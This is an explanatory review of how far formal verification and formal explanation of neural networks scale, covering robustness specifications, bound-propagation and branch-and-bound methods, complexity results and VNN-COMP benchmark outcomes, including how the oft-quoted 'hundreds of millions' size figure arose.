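# How far formal verification and formal explanation of neural networks scale, and why little effort goes into them

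## What formal tools prove about a network, and how its size is counted

Formal verification of a neural network uses mathematical proof to establish how the network behaves on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody has run. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming values by learned numbers (weights), adds other learned numbers (biases), and usually passes each result through a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and the values it computes along the way are its neurons. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a precise statement about it, then searches for a proof of the statement or an input for which it is false. Formal explainers are related tools that prove that certain features of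 an input, or certain parts of a network, are enough to determine the output.

The largest networks these tools have handled are often said to have "hundreds of millions" of parameters, or sometimes neurons. That figure means little on its own because it omits what was proved about the networks, over which inputs, and how much computing the proof took. A proof about a very large network can establish only a very narrow property.

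### What a specification contains

The question itself is the specification. It has two halves: a set of inputs, and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. Brix, Müller and colleagues, in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, their review of an annual contest between verifiers, write it in essentially this form, where N is the network:

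for every x: if x satisfies P, then N(x) satisfies Q

Most research concerns one kind of specification, local robustness. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign. It does this by computing a score for each class and choosing the class with the highest score. P is the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the photograph by more than some small amount ε, and Q is the condition that "stop sign" still gets the highest score. If ε is a single brightness step out of 255, the altered images look identical to a person. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can go up a step, down a step or stay the same, the set holds up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits and far too many to test one by one.

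A proof of local robustness applies to one photograph and one value of ε. It doesn't cover other photographs, even of the same sign from another angle. Researchers settle for such a narrow statement because a broader one would need a mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that there usually isn't one, so people approximate those inputs by small regions around known examples.

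Controllers with a handful of physical inputs allow more meaningful specifications. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that turn five measurements (distance, angles, speeds) into one of five advisories. One property written by the system's engineers requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing. This property covers a whole region of flight situations without reference to any recorded example, and a pilot would recognise it as worth proving.

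### Proofs, failed attacks and "unknown"

An attack tests a specification with little compute by searching P for an input where Q fails, usually by following the network's gradients. If it finds one, a single forward pass (one run of the network on one input) confirms the counterexample and disproves the specification. A counterexample may still exist when the attack fails, so *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that treating a failed attack as proof of robustness "confuses failure of a heuristic search with a universal quantifier".

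*Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) illustrates the difference with a toy network that has three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each, for a total of 380 parameters. Each input may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the question is whether any output lands in a forbidden rectangle. Johnson plots the outputs of 8,000 random inputs beside the exact set of reachable outputs. The exact set is a union of 1,250 flat-sided pieces, a striking number for only 49 neurons. The random samples can miss a thin part of the reachable set that extends into the rectangle, but the exact set always includes it.

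A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete, because they compute guaranteed limits on the outputs that may be looser than the true ones. Suppose the correct class's lead over its nearest rival never drops below 0.2 anywhere in P. An incomplete method might prove only that the lead stays above −0.5. That limit is correct but doesn't rule out a negative lead, so the method returns "unknown" even though the property holds. A complete method would split the problem into smaller cases until it had a yes or no for each, which can take too long to be practical.

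An experiment by Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) in *NNV3*, the latest version of a verifier from Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University, shows how much the choice of method matters. They let the weights of one layer of a digit classifier vary by 0.2% of the layer's weight range and checked whether its answers on 100 test images would stay the same. Their method proved 69 of the images safe, while an older sound method proved 13. Neither method classified any image as unsafe, and the remaining images were "unknown", so the gap of 56 images comes from the tools rather than the network.

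Some entries in the competition can give results without a sound proof, so a tool that handles a large network may not have proved anything about it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists one such tool, SobolBox, which bases its "property holds" verdict on well-spread samples. Its developer describes it as high-confidence but unsound. The Vanderbilt tool also has a sampling mode, which gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. Tumlin and colleagues added this mode for large networks because the computation needed for exact analysis grows exponentially with the number of neurons that could be either on or off.

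### Explanations are verification questions too

An explainer starts from one input and the network's answer to it, and asks which features of the input were enough to produce that answer. An abductive explanation is a set of features with two properties. Holding those features at their actual values guarantees the same answer whatever values the other features take, and dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, writes the guarantee as a formula. With v for the given input, κ for the classifier and S for the chosen features, it comes to:

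∀x : (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a four-feature example small enough to check by hand. Each feature is 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the class equals x₃. If x₁ is 0, the class is 1 whenever x₂ or x₄ is 1. The input (0, 0, 1, 1) gets class 1. Fixing features 1, 2 and 4 guarantees that class, but feature 2 is redundant because when x₁ is 0 and x₄ is 1, the class is 1 whatever the value of x₂. Features 1 and 4 form an abductive explanation. Features 3 and 4 form another, so one answer can have several correct explanations.

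The formula has the same form as a specification. P is the set of inputs that agree with v on the features in S, and Q is "the class stays the same". Marques-Silva also rewrites it as the claim that no counterexample exists, and notes that such a counterexample is called an adversarial example in machine learning. Checking a proposed explanation therefore takes one call to a verifier, and the verifier's limits also apply to the explainer. The input set is harder to verify over than in local robustness, where each feature can move only a little, because an abductive explanation lets the features outside S take any value in their range. Most of an image may turn into arbitrary noise. Researchers who want explanations of neural networks therefore often settle for distance-restricted ones, whose guarantee covers only inputs within a set distance of v.

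Explanations that use parts of a network also depend on verification queries. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies circuits, subnetworks that provably reproduce a behaviour of the whole network. It lists its reliance on these queries as a limitation because current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

### Four measures of size

The question "How large a network can a tool verify?" conflates at least four quantities. Two are the network's parameter count and neuron count. The specification sets the others, which are how many input numbers can vary and how far each can move.

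The number of parameters per neuron varies from network to network. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, or about 43 per neuron. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) computed output limits for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Each neuron has 4,096 input weights, for a total of about 1.07 billion. That is far more parameters than any network in the competition has, but the network is only one layer deep, and the experiment measured memory use (about 27 gigabytes on one graphics card) without giving a verdict on any property. Convolutional networks have fewer parameters per neuron because they reuse the same few weights at every position in an image.

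The free inputs vary just as widely. Kaulen and colleagues list them beside the parameter counts, and the two columns have little to do with each other:

| Network in the 2025 competition | Parameters | Free input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
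| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Drone controller with stability check | 275 | 6 |

The top and bottom rows show that parameter count can be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is enormous, but in its easiest specifications only one pixel may change, so at most three numbers (the pixel's red, green and blue values) can vary while the other 150,525 stay fixed. The drone controller has only 275 parameters, but its specification is about stability. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of the drone a number, rather like an energy, and if that number falls at every step from every state in a region, the drone is bound to settle. The verifier must prove this across whole rings of states, with all six state variables varying at once. The developers of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won in 2025, use checking Lyapunov functions of this kind as their example when they describe a new technique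 for hard problems.

A wider input set makes verification harder, even when the network and the number of free pixels stay the same. *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers* (Johnson, 2024) measures this effect on networks that sort malware files, rendered as greyscale images, into families. For the largest of three networks, the Vanderbilt tool took an average of 85 seconds per image when each pixel could move by one brightness step, 210 seconds at two steps, and 710 at three. The share of images it proved robust fell from 88% to 67%. Another tool, nnenum, took about 40 seconds at every width, so the extra time depends partly on the method, but its share of proved images also fell, from 90% to 64%.

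A narrow input range can also make a task tiny. Another slide in the same deck describes checking whether VGG16 withstands an attack that adds a fixed noise pattern, multiplied by a number a, to the original image, where a is at most 2×10⁻⁸. Only a varies, so the whole input set is a line segment. This can accurately be called formal verification of a 138-million-parameter network, but it is far from showing that the network is robust in any sense a user would care about.

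### Where "hundreds of millions" comes from

One way the figure has spread is easy to trace. In June 2024 Johnson presented the malware slides to IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group of researchers on dependable computing. One slide describes progress of roughly an order of magnitude a year since about 2017, "up to hundreds of millions of neurons", and refers the audience to the competition reports. The reference at the foot of the slide leads to the review by Brix and colleagues, which Johnson co-wrote, but the figure there is "up to 140 million parameters".

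So the slide confuses neurons and parameters. Adding up the layers of the standard VGG16 architecture gives about 13.6 million neurons, a tenth of its parameter count. "Hundreds" is generous even for parameters, because VGG16 was still the largest network in the 2025 competition, and the second largest, an image generator, had at most 68 million parameters and five free inputs. Johnson's slide does list the "volume" of the input set as a separate obstacle to scaling, but people leave out that qualification when they repeat the headline number.

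The competition also limits the computation behind such figures. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the time limits for all instances of one benchmark can total at most six hours. In 2022 most of the rented machines cost about three dollars an hour, so a tool's full run on one benchmark cost less than twenty dollars. The record shows that verifiers have worked within that budget on one image classifier of 138 million parameters, with specifications that start at a single pixel.

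## Theory: how verification works and why its cost grows

Most verifiers turn a specification into a minimization problem. For the stop-sign classifier and one rival class, let f(x) be the score for "stop sign" minus the rival's score on input x. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, add this subtraction to the network as one more layer and look for the smallest value of f over all permitted inputs. If that value is at least zero, no permitted input gives the rival a higher score than "stop sign".

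The exact minimum is hard to find because every ReLU puts a bend in f, and together the bends divide f into many flat pieces. Johnson's toy network with 49 neurons produced 1,250 pieces. Verifiers instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum and try to tighten it until it reaches zero.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b, and the limits on its inputs are l and u. An output is smallest when the inputs with positive weights sit at their lower limits and the inputs with negative weights sit at their upper limits. Write W⁺ for the matrix that keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ for the one that keeps only the negative weights, with zeros elsewhere. Then:

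lower limit of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Applying ReLU to both limits gives the limits for the next layer's inputs.

These limits are sound but often loose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show why with two neurons. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the neurons compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both outputs have the range [−2, 2]. The next layer computes z = y₁ + y₂. Interval propagation adds the limits and gets [−4, 4], but z could reach 4 only if x₂ were 1 and −1 at once. The x₂ terms cancel in the sum, so z = 2x₁ and its true range is [−2, 2].

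The error compounds with depth. If ten layers in a row have these weights and no ReLUs, the intervals double at every layer and end at ±1,024, while the true values double only every second layer and end at ±32.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, the algorithm at the core of α,β-CROWN, avoids this error by keeping each limit as a formula in the original inputs for as long as possible. It works backwards from the output. In the example, it starts with z = y₁ + y₂, substitutes x₁ + x₂ for y₁ and x₁ − x₂ for y₂, and simplifies the result to 2x₁. It applies the range of x₁ only after this step, so it gets the exact answer, [−2, 2].

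ReLUs complicate the substitution. If a neuron's input is positive for every permitted x, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it is always negative, the ReLU outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so the substitution stays exact. The trouble comes from undecided neurons, whose input can be negative or positive. For an undecided neuron whose input t ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), CROWN traps the ReLU between two straight lines:

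λt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), where λ can be any number from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin with slope λ.

To find a lower limit on f, the backward pass writes f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, which can be rewritten in terms of the previous layer's outputs. The pass repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain, in a formula a·x + b. If each input can move by up to ε from a starting point x₀, the formula's smallest value can be computed directly as a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

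Adding ReLUs to the two-neuron example shows how bounding each ReLU with lines loses precision. Let f = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). Its true range is [0, 2], and interval propagation gives [0, 4]. For both neurons, the upper line for ReLU(t) is (t + 2)/2, so f is at most (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2, which equals x₁ + 2 and cannot exceed 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still above the true maximum of 2.

The lower limit depends on λ. With slope λ for both neurons, f is at least λ(y₁ + y₂) = 2λx₁, which can fall to −2λ. A slope of 1 gives −2, which is worse than the interval result, while a slope of 0 gives the exact answer, 0. In a large network, the best slope for each neuron isn't known in advance, so the α-CROWN algorithm makes every slope an adjustable number, α, and improves all of them by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct limit, so the verifier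 can stop the search at any point without risking a false proof.

### Branch and bound

Better slopes can't lower the upper limit of 3, because the upper line has no slope to adjust. Suppose the specification requires f to stay below 2.5. It holds, but linear bounds alone can't prove it. A complete verifier then picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. In each case that ReLU is linear and needs no enclosing lines.

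The verifier first splits on y₁. If y₁ ≤ 0, f is at most (y₂ + 2)/2, which never exceeds 2, so this case is proved. If y₁ ≥ 0, the limit is still 3, so the verifier splits again, on y₂. Here f equals 2x₁ if y₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ if y₂ ≤ 0. Neither can exceed 2, so the verifier has proved the property in three cases.

The verifier also has to use the condition that defines each case. When y₁ ≥ 0 and the slope for y₂ is 0, f is at least y₁, so it is at least 0. But the backward pass replaces y₁ with x₁ + x₂ and minimises that over the whole square of inputs, which gives −2 at the corner where both inputs are −1. That corner is outside this case because y₁ is negative there. The β-CROWN algorithm corrects this by subtracting β·y₁ from the formula, with β ≥ 0. Since y₁ isn't negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the formula, so the limit stays correct. With β = 1, the formula becomes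 0, the exact minimum. The algorithm uses one β for each split and tunes them by gradient ascent along with the slopes.

This trick makes β-CROWN faster than earlier methods, which solved a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) for every case. β-CROWN needs only matrix multiplications, which a graphics card can run for thousands of cases at once. Zhou and colleagues save further work by using what the verifier proves in one case to narrow the others. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that leave neurons 1 and 3 both off. Then any counterexample must have at least one of them on. If z₁ and z₃ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", that gives the inequality z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, called a cutting plane, which the verifier can add to every remaining case. If the proof would have worked with neuron 3 alone off, the verifier can add the stronger constraint z₃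 = 1, which rules out more combinations.

Once a case has no undecided neurons left, the network is linear there, so the verifier can compute the exact minimum and either prove the property for that case or produce a counterexample. The method is therefore complete, given enough time.

### What each step costs

A forward pass uses each weight once for every output that depends on it. Interval propagation does this twice, once for the lower limits and once for the upper limits, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. It also stores two numbers per neuron instead of one.

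One backward pass of CROWN, from a single output to the inputs, also takes about as much computation as a forward pass. But the enclosing lines depend on l and u, so the verifier first needs both limits for every undecided neuron, and each limit takes a separate backward pass. In a fully connected network with layers of equal width, the average neuron is halfway through, so each of its two passes covers half the network. Together they take roughly as much computation as one forward pass. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so computing linear bounds for it takes at most about as much work as 300 forward passes. VGG16 has 13.6 million neurons, so the same estimate would be in the millions if most were undecided, although each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only part of the layer before. A quick interval pass beforehand can reduce the work by settling some neurons.

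Memory grows because the verifier handles a layer's neurons together. For a layer of h neurons, the coefficients in the backward pass form a table of about h × h numbers, as large as the layer's weight matrix. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate peak memory at (d + C)h² numbers for d layers, where C is the number of such tables in memory at once. With four layers and between one and four tables, that is 1.25 to 2 times the memory for the weights alone. Convolutional networks save memory by reusing a few weights at every position of an image, but they lose part of that saving during verification because the slopes, and therefore the coefficients, differ from position to position.

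Each gradient step on the slopes repeats a backward pass and also computes its gradient. The slopes also take up memory, because the best slope for a neuron depends on which limit the verifier is computing. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's branching runs, the slopes rather than the weights were the memory bottleneck.

Branching has no comparable limit, because every split can double the number of cases. Twenty splits can produce about a million cases, each with its own bound computation. Splitting all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that enumerating every case works only for very small networks. Their verifier splits on a neuron only when it has to, and in their experiments it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

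### Why no fast method works for every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, and this open question is called P versus NP.

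The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations joined by "or", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

We can build a network whose output shows whether the formula has a solution. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not X" becomes 1 − x. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 0 if at least one term is true and 1 if all are false. The sum of these expressions over all clauses is the number of violated clauses.

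A network's inputs can also take values such as 0.5, which correspond to neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added a small group of neurons to exclude these values, but Sälzer and Lange found that the group allows every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), the distance of x from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. They also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which must show that if a counterexample exists, there is one short enough to write down and check.

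With the repair, a single hidden layer is enough. For n variables, the network sums the n distances and subtracts the number of violated clauses. Its output can't exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 exactly when the inputs encode a solution. The example has four variables and three clauses, so the network needs 11 ReLUs, and the specification is "the output stays below 2". Setting X₁ and X₂ to true and the rest to false satisfies the formula and gives an output of 2, which violates the specification. Setting every variable to false violates the first clause and gives an output of 1. A verifier that handled all such networks quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

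Strictly, the NP-complete task is finding a counterexample, and a counterexample is short and easy to check. No one knows how to write comparably short proofs that no counterexample exists, and a branch-and-bound proof consists of the whole tree of cases.

### What this implies for trained networks

NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, including networks built to encode a logic puzzle. It implies that no verifier is fast on every network unless P equals NP, but it doesn't determine how long a verifier will take on a network trained to recognise road signs.

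Sälzer and Lange also show that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed bound, however many inputs the network has. The verifier can try every on-off pattern of the ReLUs and solve an easy linear program for each. The same reasoning applies to a large network in which all but a few ReLUs are fixed on or off for the whole input set, so the number of ReLUs that can still switch is a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters. A wider input set leaves more ReLUs able to switch, which fits the rising times in Johnson's malware experiment.

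Adding a little random noise to a network's weights probably doesn't make exact verification easy in general, so the difficulty isn't limited to networks with exactly chosen weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks with weights no larger than 1, adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to each weight. If a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial time on average over the noise, for every starting network, then randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP quickly, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

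For the proof to work, the noise must rarely change the answer. The proof therefore uses only formulas that either have a solution or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. The gap between these two cases grows with the number of clauses, and it grows faster than the combined effect of the noise. With 64 clauses, the smallest size in the proof, noise changes the answer in fewer than 1 in 2,900 trials.

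Soltanalian states that the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard. Hard networks have hard neighbours, but whether training leads to such neighbourhoods must be tested by experiment.

Having few inputs limits the work of verification, but the limit can still be too high to help. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n to the power of k × d flat pieces, which a verifier can check one by one. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the limit is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹. That is far below 10⁹⁰ but still too many to check. The paper proves that, under a standard assumption, any algorithm's worst-case running time must include the network's size raised to a power that grows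 with d. It also shows that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

### The refuted hypothesis

Froese and colleagues went further and concluded that visiting every piece is essentially the best possible method. Their conclusion assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. A 3-SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, so a better algorithm can shrink the exponent only by a constant factor.

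The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose exponent grows as n·log log n/√(log n), which is slower than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that refutation on 16 October with no human input. Both companies formalised their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

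NP-completeness still holds because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The new running time is still far above polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Froese and colleagues' result that d must appear in the exponent also holds, because it rests on a different assumption. But the claim that enumeration is essentially optimal has lost its support, as has any other lower bound for verifiers or explainers that assumed the hypothesis. Fortnow points out that these claims may still be true. However, nobody now has a proof of them from a believable assumption.

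In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch suggests assuming instead that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(nᶜ). Researchers would have to derive their lower bounds again from this weaker assumption, and the new bounds would be weaker.

The refutation doesn't by itself provide a faster verifier, and Fortnow doesn't mention one in his post. One obstacle is the size of the encoding. The new running time depends on the number of variables in a 3-SAT formula, so a verifier would first have to translate the network into such a formula, reproducing its arithmetic bit by bit. As a rough estimate, multiplying a 32-bit number by a fixed weight takes up to a thousand extra variables, so an ACAS Xu network, with about 13,000 parameters, would need up to about 13 million.

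Branch and bound has at most 300 on-off choices to settle for the same network. For the 3-SAT algorithm to compete, its exponent would have to fall from 13 million to 300, a factor of more than 40,000. At n = 13 million, the expression log log n/√(log n) is about 0.94 (with base-2 logarithms and the unknown leading constant set to 1), which reduces the exponent by 6%. Fortnow describes the same obstacle for the travelling salesman problem, where translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no improvement.

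OpenAI's algorithm has a more basic limitation, which Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* from the settings in OpenAI's paper. Even the faster version of the algorithm just tries all assignments on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula of that size. The refutation removes a reason to believe that much faster exact verifiers are impossible, but this algorithm won't provide one.

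### Checking a text model from the outside

All the methods so far read the network's weights, but outsiders can often only send texts to a commercial language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound for this black-box setting. In the worst case, a sound verifier needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible texts, which grows as the vocabulary size to the power of the maximum text length in tokens (words or pieces of words). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

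A sound verifier can't skip any text. Suppose it leaves one untried and declares the model safe. Another model could give identical answers to all the other texts and a forbidden answer to that one. The verifier would get the same results from both models, so it would wrongly declare the second one safe too.

This argument fails when the verifier has access to the weights, because it can then compute limits for a whole set of inputs at once. Suppose a single-layer classifier has the score w·x + b. If every pixel value in an image x₀ can change by up to ε, the lowest possible score is w·x₀ + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). For a small colour image, this one calculation covers all 3³⁰⁷² variants from the stop-sign example. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, so a verifier can set limits on each number that cover several alternative words, then propagate those limits through the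 network. The limits get looser with depth and NP-hardness still applies, but the number of possible texts no longer sets a minimum on the work.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend limiting the check to sets of texts that a compact rule can describe, and propose approximating the model with a weighted automaton, which is simpler and easier to analyse. Random testing avoids the bound only because it is not sound.

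## Competition results, and whether the verdicts hold on real hardware

Only experiments can show how well verifiers perform on trained networks. The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, a competition between verifiers that grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of the latest round, which ended in Lisbon in July 2026.

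### Rules and scoring

Each benchmark in the competition is a set of related problems. Every tool reads the same files, with networks in the ONNX format and specifications in VNN-LIB. The organisers run the tools on rented machines, and each team picks one of three machine types that cost the same. One type has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have fewer processors and one graphics card each. The time limits for the problems in a benchmark should total at most six hours, but two benchmarks in 2026 had totals of 11.5 and 15 hours.

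A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add them up.

A score of 100 therefore doesn't mean that a tool solved every problem. On a set of image classifiers trained to resist attacks, α,β-CROWN scored 100 in 2026 by solving 38 of 60 problems. That benchmark deliberately includes hard cases. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, had first run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of the same six networks, with a 1,000-second limit for each. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of them, after about 35 days of computing in total on those properties.

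### The 2026 results

α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on seven benchmarks show how little the size of a network determines the outcome:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Free input numbers | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with stability check | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 100% |
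| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

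The vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind language models to images, have the lowest share. These tiny versions have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

A problem also counts as solved when a tool finds a counterexample instead of a proof. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, so the 80% consists entirely of counterexamples. In the competition's second track, four tools solved all six problems of an aerospace benchmark, again only by finding counterexamples. That benchmark has by far the most free inputs, at 1.2 million.

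The shares also depend on how the proposers chose the problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose networks sort small photographs into 100 classes, and left out every image that the basic CROWN algorithm could verify. For the vision transformers, the team also left out images on which an attack succeeded. The 80% and 62% are therefore success rates on problems of middling difficulty, not the shares of all images on which these classifiers are robust.

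The table omits a benchmark that tests a small object detector based on a design called YOLO, because its published figures can't be right. Ladner and colleagues list it with 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 free inputs, as Kaulen and colleagues did the year before. Those figures are nearly the same as the ones for NN4Sys, a set of networks for databases and video streaming. But the YOLO benchmark contains only one network, so it can't have a range of sizes, and its input is an image of 52 by 52 pixels in three colours, or 8,112 numbers. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 properties, but that isn't evidence that it can verify a 37-million-parameter detector.

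Kaulen's deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple, shows that proving properties is harder than finding counterexamples. It runs a standard gradient attack and then computes linear bounds with tuned slopes, but never splits a problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On the malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties against the winner's 121, so that benchmark no longer distinguishes good verifiers from basic ones. On CIFAR-100 it proved none, as expected after the filtering. SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, which accounts for some of the gap, but most proofs in the competition seem to need case splitting or other refinements.

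### VGG16

Claims about very large networks rest mainly on the VGG16 benchmark, which Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed in 2022 to increase the size of the networks that tools analyse. Its 18 properties all concern the same network and range from changes to one randomly chosen pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. Bak's description doesn't state how much each value may change, and the usefulness of a proof over all pixels depends on that amount.

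α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in 2026. Vibecheck, a new tool that Bak co-developed, proved 16, and the verifiers PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Nobody found a counterexample. Five other tools, including the Vanderbilt group's NNV, entered the benchmark and solved nothing. The time limits for the 18 properties total six hours, an average of 20 minutes each, so α,β-CROWN needed at most six hours for the whole set on a machine with one 24-gigabyte graphics card.

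A general-purpose verifier has handled VGG16, a 138-million-parameter classifier, with every input value free, which is stronger evidence than single-pixel proofs would be. A second tool reached 16 of the same 18 verdicts. But the evidence is limited because no tool has found a counterexample on VGG16. The competition catches a false proof when another tool finds an input that breaks the property, so any false proof on this benchmark would have gone undetected.

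The evidence behind "hundreds of millions" is therefore one network, VGG16, and 18 properties. It doesn't suggest that tools can verify other networks of that size, or even much smaller ones. Four tools proved at least 15 of the VGG16 properties, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any property of the drone controller, which is half a million times smaller. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the controller's problems allowed only 27 seconds each on average, but PyRAT proved 15 of the VGG16 properties and none of the controller's.

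### Progress since the first verifiers

Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. Five years later, the competition added VGG16, which has about 10,000 times as many parameters. That growth roughly fits Johnson's "order of magnitude a year", but no benchmark since 2022 has contained a larger network.

Speed has improved far more steadily. The original ACAS Xu runs took anywhere from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN solved most of them in under three seconds. A new version of the VNN-LIB specification format can also describe properties that involve several networks, or several runs of one network. All the main-track benchmarks now come in both the old and new versions.

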